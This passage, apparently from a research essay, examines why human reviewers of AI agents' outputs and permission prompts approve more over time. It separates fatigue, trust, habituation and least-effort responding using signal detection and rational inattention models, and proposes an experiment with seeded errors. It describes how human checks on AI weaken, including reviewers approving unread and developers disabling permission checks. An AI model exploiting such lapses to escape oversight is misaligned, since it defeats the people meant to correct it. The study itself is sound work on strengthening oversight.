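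Rejections were slightly quicker than approvals, averaging 11.2 minutes against 12.9. These officers were judging customers' requests rather than a machine's output. The dips show only that people who make many hard decisions a day don't necessarily become more likely to say yes.

### Judges who went back to their old ways

Exposure to a machine's advice can also make people follow it less. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment before deciding on bail. The assessment is a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, analysed more than a million criminal cases from the state. Bail decisions changed markedly after the law took effect, though releases rose only a little. The changes then faded as judges returned to their previous habits.

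The judges did not rely on the scores more each year, so growing familiarity does not always make people more accepting. They may have had reason to rely on the scores less, since missed court dates and crime before trial both increased. They could also return to their established way of deciding bail. Doctors have their own established ways of making decisions too, but someone who can't read shell commands has no independent way to judge an agent's next command.

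Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 and found that the form of the advice also matters. The risk predictions that judges received stayed the same during this period, but the recommendations attached to them changed, and the judges' decisions changed with the recommendations. A recommendation gives a busy judge a ready answer, and perhaps some protection from blame if a release goes wrong.

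*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a tool for predicting reoffending, criticizes many researchers for assuming without evidence that officials rely on such tools uncritically. The Kentucky data support that criticism, at least for people who had done the job for years without the tool.

### The cheapest response

People under load tend to favour whichever response takes the least effort, which would explain most of these cases. The design of the task determines whether that response is yes or no.

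| Task | Cheapest response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Answer an agent's permission prompts | Approve | Anthropic's testers approved more dangerous commands after 50 prompts |
| Act on a reminder about a patient's care | Dismiss | Clinicians with more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share |
| Decide whether to ease a loan's terms | Refuse | Approvals fell before lunch and after 17:00 |
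| Decide on parole | Deny | Judges released fewer prisoners late in a session |
| Rate how urgent a caller's problem is | None, since every call needs a rating | Nurses' ratings hardly changed over a shift |

People also switch off whatever interrupts them, which can mean ignoring a machine's output or accepting it unchecked. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, cites hospitals where staff exhausted by alarms disabled them, and so stopped hearing the machine's warnings. Developers who disable permission checks let the machine act without their approval.

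The cost of responding can shift the criterion even if the reviewer reads every output as carefully as before. Suppose that rejecting an output takes t minutes longer than accepting it, where t is negative if accepting takes longer. Let w be the value of a minute, which is 1 on a quiet day and more on a busy one. Suppose also that a false rejection does F minutes' worth of harm and a miss does M, both valued at the quiet-day rate. The earlier formula for the best criterion then becomes

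c = (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (F + wt)/(M − wt) ]

where p is again the share of outputs that are bad. The table below uses a d′ of 2.5, a p of 5%, an F of 10 and an M of 50. A minute is worth three times as much on the busy day.

| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting takes 3 minutes longer, quiet day | 72% | 3% | 94% |
| Rejecting takes 3 minutes longer, busy day | 65% | 2% | 95% |
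| Accepting takes 3 minutes longer, quiet day | 81% | 5% | 91% |
| Accepting takes 3 minutes longer, busy day | 96% | 21% | 75% |

The same rush makes this reviewer more lenient with one interface and much stricter with the other. If rushing also lowered d′, the extra minutes would affect the decision even more, because a reviewer who can barely tell good outputs from bad has little else to base it on.

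The weakness of this explanation is that once a researcher knows which way people drifted, they can usually find a sense in which that response took little effort. Which response takes the least effort also depends on how far ahead one looks. Dismissing the catheter alert saved a few seconds at the time, but the alert returned until someone answered it. An overloaded reviewer may also have a third option besides accepting or rejecting. A maintainer of an open-source project can ignore a pull request, which is even less work than approving it and adds no bad code to the software.

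A fair test has to set the trade-offs reviewers face in advance and then vary them. Most of the studies in the first table don't do this. In Ancker's data, the clinicians with the most visits should have been the most eager to save time, but they accepted as many reminders as anyone else.

### Raising the price of saying no

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment that varied how much work it took to reject an AI's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this study on automation bias. The 2,784 participants, all online workers in the US, each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. Half of the participants only had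 to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

Participants who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors, as expected if people choose the response that takes the least effort, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised the criterion for rejecting a figure without making people worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

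According to the paper's abstract, requiring corrections "reduced human engagement", but the results section describes only a weak tendency to underreport errors. The type of error mattered far more than having to type corrections. Participants caught 82% of figures with a simple slip such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that broke the task's definitions, which they could recognise only if they understood the rules.

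The small effect is unsurprising because checking took little extra effort, since the right figure was usually in the table on the same screen. A reviewer who rejects an agent's pull request may have to explain the fault, wait for another version and read it all again, but we can't tell from the experiment how much larger the effect would be in that case.

Beck and colleagues also varied the AI's apparent track record. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the others, but this made no difference to how people judged the remaining seven. Reviewers who learned from experience should have become more suspicious after three errors, but nobody told participants whether their answers were right. People in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also mostly failed to adjust to an unreliable adviser when they got no feedback. In the Beck study, a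 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect either.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their general attitude to AI a week or more earlier. Those with a more favourable view missed more errors and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the gap. But the result suggests that some of reviewers' leniency toward an AI exists before they see any of its work.

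Ten tables are too few to tire anyone, and the experiment did not vary the workload. It therefore supports only half of the least-effort account, that people reject less when rejecting takes more effort. Whether that effort deters people more on the three-hundredth output than on the third is still untested. Beck and colleagues suggest removing the extra effort of rejecting by having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the ones the first group rejects.

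## Why can approval records not tell fatigue from trust?

Most organisations that review AI output keep a log of approvals and little else. Approvals can rise in the same way whether reviewers are tired, trust the AI more or want to avoid the effort of rejecting. The catch rate and the false rejection rate rule out some explanations, but they often can't separate fatigue from trust, because either one can lead a reviewer to stop checking the output.

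### Which changes raise the approval rate?

Suppose 5% of outputs are bad, and a reviewer rejects 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. The reviewer then approves 86.5% of all outputs. The table shows what happens if only the criterion rises or only sensitivity falls:

| | Starting point | Only the criterion (c) rises | Only sensitivity (d′) falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 60% | 70% |
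| False rejection rate | 10% | 3% | 17% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Approval rate | 86.5% | 94% | 80% |
| Bad outputs approved, per 1,000 outputs | 10 | 20 | 15 |

The approval rate mostly reflects how the reviewer treats good outputs, because they make up 95% of the total. A ten-point fall in the false rejection rate raises the approval rate by 9.5 points, while the same fall in the catch rate raises it by only half a point. If the only change is that the reviewer gets worse at telling good outputs from bad, they approve more bad ones but reject more good ones, so the approval rate falls.

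A small exception occurs when the AI's faults become subtler but the reviewer demands as much evidence as before. If d′ falls to 1.5, the reviewer still rejects 10% of good outputs but now catches only 58% of bad ones, and the approval rate rises by about one point. Even if the faults became invisible, the approval rate would reach only 90%. The calculated c also rises, from 0.2 to 0.5, although the reviewer's standard hasn't changed. c measures the threshold from the midpoint between good and bad outputs, and that midpoint has moved.

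Many studies of AI advice measure only people's accuracy and how often they agree with the AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that these measures don't show whether people have changed how much evidence they require. Such a change isn't necessarily harmful. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a lean toward accepting advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the person is.

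### A criterion that shifts during real work

During a session, specialists who read mammograms seem to change their threshold for recalling women for further tests. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed decisions by 360 specialists in England on more than a million women. The specialists recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman, so the share they cleared rose from 95.3% to 96.8%. The time they spent on each woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

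As the session went on, the specialists raised fewer false alarms, and their cancer detection rate did not clearly fall. A log of approvals would show only that they cleared more cases, which would look like fatigue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved over the session, because the specialists needed stronger evidence to flag a case (a higher criterion) while their ability to tell cancer from normal tissue (d′) stayed about the same. They estimate the change for every five extra women, though, and compounding their 95% interval over 200 women gives a range from about a fifth fewer cancers detected to 3% more, so detection may still have fallen.

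A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a similar rise in the share cleared. Over the first 100 cases in a session, false alarms fell by 19%, but detected cancers also fell slightly, by 5%.

The catch and false rejection rates also don't show why the English specialists' criterion rose. The specialists initially recalled about 5% of women after at least eight hours away, and about 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes. Recovery with rest suggests fatigue, but they may also have started each session expecting more cancers than they found, then adjusted. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind. They think time on the task affects people much as rare targets do in a visual search, so that they search for less time and require stronger evidence.

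### The cost of paying attention

Economists have a model of how the cost of attention and prior expectations combine. It is called rational inattention, and it assumes that people learn only as much about their options as is worth the effort. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how such a person chooses. For a reviewer who can either approve or reject, their result is

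ln[chance of approving / chance of rejecting] = ln(p0/(1 − p0)) + Δu/λ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of approving one particular output. The other symbols are:

- p0, the reviewer's starting tendency, which is the chance that they approve an output before they have looked at it
- Δu, how much better it would be to approve this output than to reject it, which is positive for a good output and negative for a bad one
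- λ, the cost of attention, which is the price of each unit of information in the same units as Δu

The model measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. The reviewer's total effort is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions they need answered.

Fatigue raises λ, which shrinks Δu/λ for good and bad outputs alike, so the decision depends less on the output and more on p0. Andersson and colleagues used this model to predict that tired nurses would fall back on their usual ratings. Trust raises p0, because a reviewer who expects fewer bad outputs starts out more inclined to approve.

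Fatigue can change both λ and p0, because p0 is part of the reviewer's best strategy and so depends on the cost of attention as well as on expectations. If the reviewer is right about how common bad outputs are, p0 also equals the approval rate. An approval log then measures p0 and nothing else in the formula, and either fatigue or trust can change p0.

Suppose that rejecting a good output wastes 10 minutes and approving a bad one wastes 100, so Δu is 10 for good outputs and −100 for bad ones. If a share p of outputs is bad, solving the model gives

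p0 = (1 − p)/(1 − e^(−100/λ)) − p/(e^(10/λ) − 1)

as long as the answer is between 0 and 1. When 5% of outputs are bad, a λ of 20 means that finding out for certain whether an output is bad takes about 4 minutes' worth of effort on average. A λ of 80 means about 16.

| | Starting point | Tired reviewer | Trusting reviewer, better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are bad | 5% | 5% | 2% |
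| Cost of attention (λ) | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Approval rate (p0) | 87.9% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 14% | 87% |
| False rejection rate | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| d′ | 3.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| c | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The tired reviewer and the trusting one have the same approval rate, but the tired one misses most of the bad outputs. The catch and false rejection rates do distinguish fatigue from trust here, because both raise c, but fatigue also lowers d′, while trust leaves it almost unchanged. This would also hold if the trust were misplaced. If the trusting reviewer believed that 2% of outputs were bad when the true share was still 5%, the catch rate would still be 87%, and the approval rate would be 93%.

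The approval rate may not consistently rise or fall as the reviewer tires. At a λ of 40, it is 86%, slightly lower than at the start, although the catch rate has fallen to 67%.

A low d′ also doesn't prove fatigue in this model. The formula contains only the ratio of Δu to λ, so lowering the stakes has the same effect as raising the effort attention requires, as Matějka and McKay note. A rested reviewer who cares a quarter as much about the result will make the same decisions as the tired reviewer in the table.

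Approval records show no difference between fatigue and trust once the reviewer stops reading the outputs. With 5% of outputs bad, a reviewer whose λ rises above about 93 does best to approve everything unread. A rested reviewer with a λ of 20 does best to do the same if they believe that fewer than about 0.3% of outputs are bad. Both have a catch rate and a false rejection rate of zero. Rejection has a starting probability of zero for both reviewers, and *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) explains that people in this model never choose such an option, however good it would be.

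The model assumes that reviewers know how common bad outputs are and plan their attention perfectly. Andersson and colleagues concede that the model probably makes the effect of fatigue sound more conscious and rational than it is. The model also fits habituation poorly, because a habituated reviewer hasn't decided to pay less attention.

### Approving without opening

Many reviewers open some outputs and approve the rest unread. Suppose a reviewer opens a share q of outputs, and rejects 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones that they open. The overall catch rate is then 80% of q, and the false rejection rate is 5% of q. The table shows what happens when q falls from 0.9 to 0.5, with 5% of outputs bad:

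| | Opens 90% at random | Opens 50% at random | Opens 50%, including most of the bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| False rejection rate | 4.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Approval rate | 92% | 96% | 94.5% |
| d′ | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| c | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

When the reviewer opens only half of the outputs at random, d′ falls and c rises. The figures are the same whether the reviewer opened fewer because they were tired or because a run of clean checks had made them confident in the AI. In the rational inattention model, a large fall in d′ suggested fatigue or indifference, but here a rested and conscientious reviewer produces one by trusting the AI. Their judgement of the outputs they open has not changed, as with the overloaded reviewer whose unread outputs pass.

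The right-hand column shows a reviewer who chooses well which outputs to open. They also open half of them, but that half includes 80% of the bad ones, perhaps because the reviewer picks large or unusual changes, which are riskier. Their d′ stays at 2.3 and only c rises, so they seem more lenient, although they have only become more selective about what they open. A tired reviewer might choose this way to save effort, and a trusting one might do so because the rest seems safe.

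Researchers who study vigilance noticed this problem early. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1963 review in which Jerison and Pickett focused on whether watchers chose to attend to the display at all. They compared this to experiments in which an animal must respond before the next event appears. Looking away, like skipping outputs, can be mistaken for a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

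Analysts could measure q with software that records which outputs a reviewer opens. They could then calculate d′ and c for the opened outputs alone to see whether the reviewer's judgement had changed, but they still wouldn't know why the reviewer had stopped opening the others.

### What else changes with exposure?

Approvals can also rise with exposure for reasons that have nothing to do with fatigue or trust:

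| What changes | Approval rate | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI makes fewer mistakes, which are as visible as before | Rises | Same | Same |
| Outputs become easier to judge | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Reviewers become more skilled | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Strict reviewers leave | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Reviewers open fewer outputs | Rises | Falls | Falls |

Approval rates can rise because the AI has improved. Developers keep updating their models, so the hundredth output a reviewer sees often comes from a better system than the first. The agents in *Habituation at the Gate*, for example, received updates during the study.

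Approvals may rise because the outputs under review get easier. People may learn which jobs an AI does well and give it more of those, and reviewers may leave the difficult cases for another time. The English mammography data allowed an unusually good check on this, because in one arm of the trial that produced the data, two specialists read the same mammograms in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the order of the cases can't explain the decline.

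**Growing skill.** Practice can raise the approval rate by making reviewers better at recognising good outputs. In the first table of this section, a reviewer whose d′ rose from 1.5 to 2.1 would approve 86.5% of outputs instead of 80%, and would also catch more faults. In signal detection theory, catching more faults while rejecting fewer good outputs means that sensitivity has improved, though it is easy to mistake this for a change in standards. At a symposium in 1961, a participant reported that watchers caught more targets and raised fewer false alarms after a day's practice, and supposed that their criteria had become stricter. According to Klein and Feltmate, Donald Broadbent replied "No, that is not so" and went to the blackboard to explain the theory.

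The average approval rate can rise because strict reviewers leave, even if nobody's judgment changes. Suppose 50 strict reviewers approve 80% of outputs and 50 lenient ones approve 95%. If 40 of the strict reviewers leave, the average rises from 87.5% to 92.5%. Comparing reviewers with their own earlier decisions avoids this problem, but it covers only those who stayed. The AI may have worked best for them, in which case their rising approvals would be justified but unrepresentative. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues addressed the equivalent problem within a session by repeating their analysis for sessions of different minimum lengths. Recalls declined in every analysis, so the decline was not only due to specialists who recalled few women working longer without a break.

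Several of these changes can happen at once and partly cancel out. For example, if reviewers become more skilled but open fewer outputs, the catch rate may stay level for months while the approval rate climbs.

### Changing one cause at a time

More approval records would not solve the problem, because they would be just as ambiguous. Researchers need something that changes one cause without changing the others.

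Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, shows how this can work when the researcher sees people's choices but not how good each option was for them. Someone reading an approval log is in the same position. Earlier methods required assuming a particular mathematical form for people's hidden preferences and for the cost of information. Wang's method avoids those assumptions, but it needs one observed factor that changes the payoff and another that changes the cost of information without changing the payoff. Both must be unrelated to the hidden preferences.

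Wang applied the method to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. The payoff varied with the wage, and the effort needed to learn about a task varied with how clearly the posting described it. Workers accepted an average of 2.6% of tasks. The model predicts that they would accept 8.9% of the same tasks at the same wages if learning about them took half the effort. That effort made workers accept fewer tasks because their default was to skip them. It would lead someone who approves nearly every permission prompt to approve more.

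The method can't be applied directly to trust, because Wang assumes that people already know how payoffs are distributed, and a reviewer who trusts an AI too much is wrong about that distribution. But the same logic applies, so to measure the effect of fatigue, researchers need reviewers who differ in tiredness but judge the same outputs and have the same experience of the AI. To measure the effect of trust, they need equally rested reviewers who have different reasons to trust the AI.

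Ordinary work sometimes provides such a comparison, as the overlap between the Swedish nurses' shifts did for fatigue. When it doesn't, researchers have to run an experiment that changes how tired the reviewers are or how much they trust the AI.

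## What study would separate fatigue from trust?

An experiment could separate fatigue from trust by tiring some reviewers, giving some a reason to trust the AI, and then showing everyone the same outputs. Recent studies contain most parts of such an experiment, but none described below varies both fatigue and trust in an AI.

### Two coin tosses

Suppose the reviewers are professional developers, and the outputs are short code changes by an AI. The experimenters plant a known fault in some of the changes. Each reviewer works through three blocks in a little over three hours:

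1. The opening block has 20 changes, and the reviewer learns after each decision whether the change was good. A coin toss decides whether one of the 20 is bad (5%) or six are (30%).
2. The work block lasts 90 minutes and gives no feedback. A second coin toss decides whether changes arrive at 20 or 60 per hour. One change in 30 is bad at either rate.
3. The test block has the same 40 changes for everyone, with 90 seconds for each and no feedback. Four contain seeded errors, in positions that a computer picks at random for each reviewer.

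The first toss sets the AI's track record and the second sets the load. Because the tosses are independent, the experimenters can measure the effect of load among reviewers who saw the same track record, and the effect of the track record among reviewers who had the same load.

A difference between groups in the test block can't come from a better AI or easier outputs, since everyone sees the same changes. It also can't come directly from a shortage of time, since everyone has 90 seconds. But a habit of hurrying could carry over, as it did in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues.

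The track record should matter a good deal if reviewers learn from it. A reviewer who starts from the Beta(1, 9) belief in the earlier example would expect errors in 6.7% of outputs after the good record and 23% after the poor one. If d′ is 2.5 and misses and false rejections are weighted equally, the best threshold for rejecting outputs would catch 58% of errors after the good record and 78% after the poor one. Reviewers need feedback to learn how often the AI errs. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues got none and didn't adjust to the AI's early errors.

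The experimenters should pay the same amount for a correct decision in every group. In the rational inattention model, a reviewer with less at stake makes the same decisions as a more tired one, so the effect of unequal pay could be mistaken for fatigue.

The heavy-load group sees 60 more of the AI's changes than the light-load group. Without feedback, reviewers should learn little about the AI's accuracy from the extra changes, but they could become more habituated. Comparing the two groups therefore can't separate fatigue from habituation without a further test.

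### Four switches

Just before the test block, the experimenters change one thing for some of the reviewers. Each change should undo the effect of one cause and leave the effects of the others mostly unchanged.

| Change before the test block | If the reviewer is tired | If the reviewer trusts the AI | If the reviewer is habituated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-minute rest | Recovers | Stays as lenient | Recovers partly |
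| The AI gets a new name | Stays tired | Treats it like any new AI | Stays habituated |
| Half of the changes carry a colleague's name | Misses more faults in both kinds | Misses more faults only in the AI's | Misses more in both, if they look alike |
| The screen gets a new layout | Stays tired | Stays as lenient | Recovers |

Any interruption can briefly make a tired person more alert, so every reviewer should read the same short notice at this point, including a control group for whom nothing changes.

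Jones and colleagues found that people rely heavily on an AI they have never used, so a reviewer who had learned to distrust the old AI may become more lenient, not stricter, when it is given a new name. The good-record and poor-record groups are predicted to become more alike. If they don't, the difference between them wasn't trust in that particular AI. The poor-record group saw five more faults in the opening block, with feedback, so its reviewers may have become better at recognising faults, a skill they would keep after the name changed. They may also believe that faults are common in code generally.

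Human and AI code can differ in difficulty, so the experimenters should show each change under the AI's name to some reviewers and under a colleague's name to others. In the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 64.9% of practitioners reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, and 10.9% reported more, so reviewers may catch more faults under the AI's name even when they are fresh. To measure trust, the experimenters should therefore test whether a good track record makes reviewers more lenient toward the AI's changes without affecting how they treat the colleague's. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-written pull requests tended to report a smaller gap in trust, but the correlation was weak (−0.13).

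A new layout might help reviewers because it is clearer than the old one, whether or not they were habituated. To rule this out, half of the reviewers should start with layout A and half with layout B. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) comes close to this part of the design. Eighty volunteers approved or denied an agent's actions on one of four screens, two of which showed the same facts in different arrangements. But the volunteers never switched screens and made only 12 decisions each, so the experiment couldn't show recovery from habituation. Yan also kept the agent's actions the same for every group and varied only how permissions worked.

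### Make rejecting the easy answer

In the main experiment, reviewers approve with one click, but to reject they must mark a faulty line and write a sentence about it. Another group does the reverse from the start, rejecting with one click and writing a sentence to approve.

If heavy load pushes reviewers toward whichever answer takes less effort, this group, for whom rejecting takes less effort, should reject more changes under heavy load, both good and bad. A good track record should still make them approve more, because trust changes what they believe about the code, not how long each answer takes. If heavy load raised approvals under both arrangements, that would count against the least-effort explanation.

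### What to record

The catch rate and false rejection rate can be used to separate a reviewer's sensitivity from their criterion for rejecting outputs, but skipping outputs can look like a change in both. The software should therefore record whether the reviewer opened each output.

An experiment with AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* shows why a study should record what reviewers look at. A model checked drafts of financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it checked something in every draft and let no wrong figure through. When they gave the rate as 3%, it made no checks on 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Across all versions of this test, the model corrected the wrong figure all 20 times that it looked at a line exposing it. Misplaced trust let errors through only by making the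 model check less, but without a record of what it looked at, it would have seemed to become worse at judging figures. People may behave differently.

Active viewing time is the time a change spends open in the front window before the reviewer decides. It is a better measure than the delay between a pull request and its review, which is mostly queueing. Keyboard activity is a poor substitute, as Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me*. In their study, 36 people used a coding agent on six short Python tasks, and in two of the tasks the agent's code had a fault that the visible checks didn't reveal. People averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed such a fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They also went without typing for a larger share of the time when they succeeded (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading. Eye movements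 and heart measurements weren't reliable signs of success. Some of the extra minutes must have been spent repairing the code, so the proposed experiment stops timing at the decision.

The experimenters should also ask reviewers how many of the AI's next 100 changes they expect to be bad. This checks whether the opening block changed their beliefs and whether heavy load did. Asking how confident they are in their own work would be less useful, because Dissanayake and colleagues found that people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks where they missed the hidden fault. Asking about errors may make reviewers more careful, so only a random half should get the question before the test block.

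### Which coefficient answers which question?

One regression can estimate the effects of load, track record and each switch together:

z(chance of rejecting) = −c + d′B + b₁L + b₂T + b₃LT + B(g₁L + g₂T) + S(h₀ + h₁L + h₂T)

As before, z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The other symbols are:

- B is +½ for a bad change and −½ for a good one
- L is 1 for a heavy load and 0 for a light one
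- T is 1 for a good track record and 0 for a poor one
- S is 1 if the reviewer got a particular switch and 0 if not, with separate values of h for each switch

With B coded this way, c and d′ have their usual meaning for reviewers with a light load and a poor track record. The model also needs a term for each reviewer's strictness and one for each change's difficulty.

| Question | The answer is yes if |
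|---|---|
| Does heavy load make reviewers more lenient? | b₁ is negative |
| Does heavy load make them worse at telling bad changes from good? | g₁ is negative |
| Does a good track record make them more lenient? | b₂ is negative |
| Does heavy load make trusting reviewers especially lenient? | b₃ is negative |
| Does rest undo the leniency that came with heavy load? | h₁ for the rest break is positive |
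| Does a new layout undo it? | h₁ for the new layout is positive |
| Does a new name undo the effect of the track record? | h₂ for the new name is positive |

For example, if heavy load cut the catch rate from 17% to 5% without affecting sensitivity, b₁ would be about −0.7. The full analysis should also let each switch affect sensitivity, because a rest might restore a tired reviewer's ability to spot faults as well as their willingness to reject.

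The pattern across the switches matters more than any single coefficient. Fatigue is the likely cause if b₁ is negative and rest removes the effect but a new layout doesn't. If the new layout removes most of the effect and rest removes only some, habituation is more likely. If neither removes the effect, reviewers may have kept the hurried pace of the work block.

A second regression should use the same factors to predict whether the reviewer opened a change. The experimenters can then repeat the first regression on only the opened changes, but that comparison is weaker because reviewers chose which changes to open, and tired reviewers may choose differently.

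### How many reviewers?

The catch rates in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, 17% early in a session and 5% later, give a plausible effect to plan for. Each reviewer in that test saw one seeded error. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.17 − 0.05)² ≈ 103

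Comparing heavy and light load takes 206 people, but testing the switches takes many more. The test of rest is whether it helps heavy-load reviewers more than light-load ones. This is an interaction, a difference between two differences, and its variance is twice that of a single difference. Each group therefore has to be twice as large, and there are four groups instead of two, so detecting an interaction of 12 points takes about four times as many people, or roughly 820. If rest raised the heavy-load group's catch rate from 5% to 17% and light-load reviewers caught 17% with or without it, the exact figure would be 1,028, because rates of 17% vary more by chance than rates of 5%. Detecting an interaction half as large would take about four times as many people.

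Giving each reviewer several seeded errors reduces the number of reviewers needed, but one person's decisions resemble each other, so a second error adds less information than a second person would. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) provides a rough guide from airport screeners who looked for fake threats. Differences between screeners accounted for 9.9% of the variation in whether they caught a threat, and differences between one screener's sessions accounted for 3.4%. If the same two sources account for about 13% of the variation in whether code reviewers catch an error, using m errors per reviewer multiplies the number of people needed by (1 + 0.13(m − 1))/m.

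| Seeded errors per reviewer | Share of the 40 test changes that is bad | People needed to compare two loads | People needed to test whether rest undoes the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 206 | 1,028 |
| 4 | 10% | 72 | 360 |
| 8 | 20% | 50 | 248 |
| 20 | 50% | 36 | 180 |

The first four errors reduce the number of people needed far more than the next sixteen do. With four errors, the full experiment would have six groups of 180 people: the control group, one group for each of the four switches, and the group with one-click rejection. That makes 1,080 people, close to the 1,053 testers Anthropic hired. The experiment would take about 3,500 hours of participants' time.

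### Seeded errors teach people to expect errors

Reviewers who find several faults will start looking for more. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Practice may have helped too, but an experiment in which the catch rate nearly doubles halfway through can't measure what happens in ordinary work.

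Also, only reviewers who catch the first seeded error learn from it that the output contains errors. Alert reviewers are more likely to catch it and become more alert as a result, so the test itself widens the gap between a fresh group and a tired one.

Reviewers get no feedback in the test block, which limits the problem. Because the seeded errors appear at random positions, the experimenters can also check for it by repeating the analysis with only the first seeded error each reviewer met in that block, before any other could have put them on guard. In the control group, that leaves about 90 people at each load, enough for a 75% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%.

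Planted errors may also differ from real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten research papers to test AI reviewers, warns that nobody knows how well such errors represent those that occur naturally. Some planted errors are also easy to spot because of how the tester made them. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures copied from another company in the same brief, because the copying left a duplicate, but 44% to 67% of the other kinds. The best errors to plant in a study of code review would be faults that an AI agent made, that someone approved, and that a developer found only later. Even these would overrepresent the kinds of fault that people eventually find.

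### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airport security has long used seeded errors in live work. In threat image projection, software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of a small share of passengers' bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. The system also alerts screeners when they miss a fake threat, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe. Many countries require the technique, and EU screeners who score too low must do extra training.

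*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses four years of records from one European airport, covering 1.2 million fake threats and 728 screeners. Software had added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags.

Screeners' scores on fake threats predict how well they catch real items. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener whose score on fake threats was one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of finding it. So a testing programme can help predict how well a reviewer catches real faults, even when its own faults are artificial and reviewers know about the programme.

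Ranking individual reviewers takes many seeded errors, however. With about 100 fake threats per screener, the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, so 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. That is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job. If one output in 35 were a seeded error, a reviewer would have to review about 3,500 outputs to see 100 seeded errors. Heavy users of coding agents might answer that many permission prompts in a few weeks. The code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* did a median of 17 reviews each, which is far too few.

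The airport's experience also reveals several problems to avoid:

- The records contain no usable false alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. A rise in catches could therefore mean sharper eyes or a lower threshold. A company testing its reviewers should also insert outputs that it knows to be good.
- Some fakes look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of the images, and by the account of Buser and colleagues about a third seemed unrealistic. Screeners also caught more of the fakes than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would stop 90% of real threats.
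- Catch rates rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they recognised images they had seen before. As more people scored near the top, it became harder to tell them apart, and the number of fakes needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled from 93 to 189.
- Instant feedback can mislead. A screener who raises an alarm and learns that the software added nothing may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A code reviewer who learns that a suspicious change "was not a test" could make the same mistake.

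### Do busy screeners miss more as time goes on?

Researchers have used these fake threats to study load and time on task together. According to Buser's thesis, Meuter and Lacherez found in 2016 that the catch rate fell by two percentage points over sessions of up to half an hour, but only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute.

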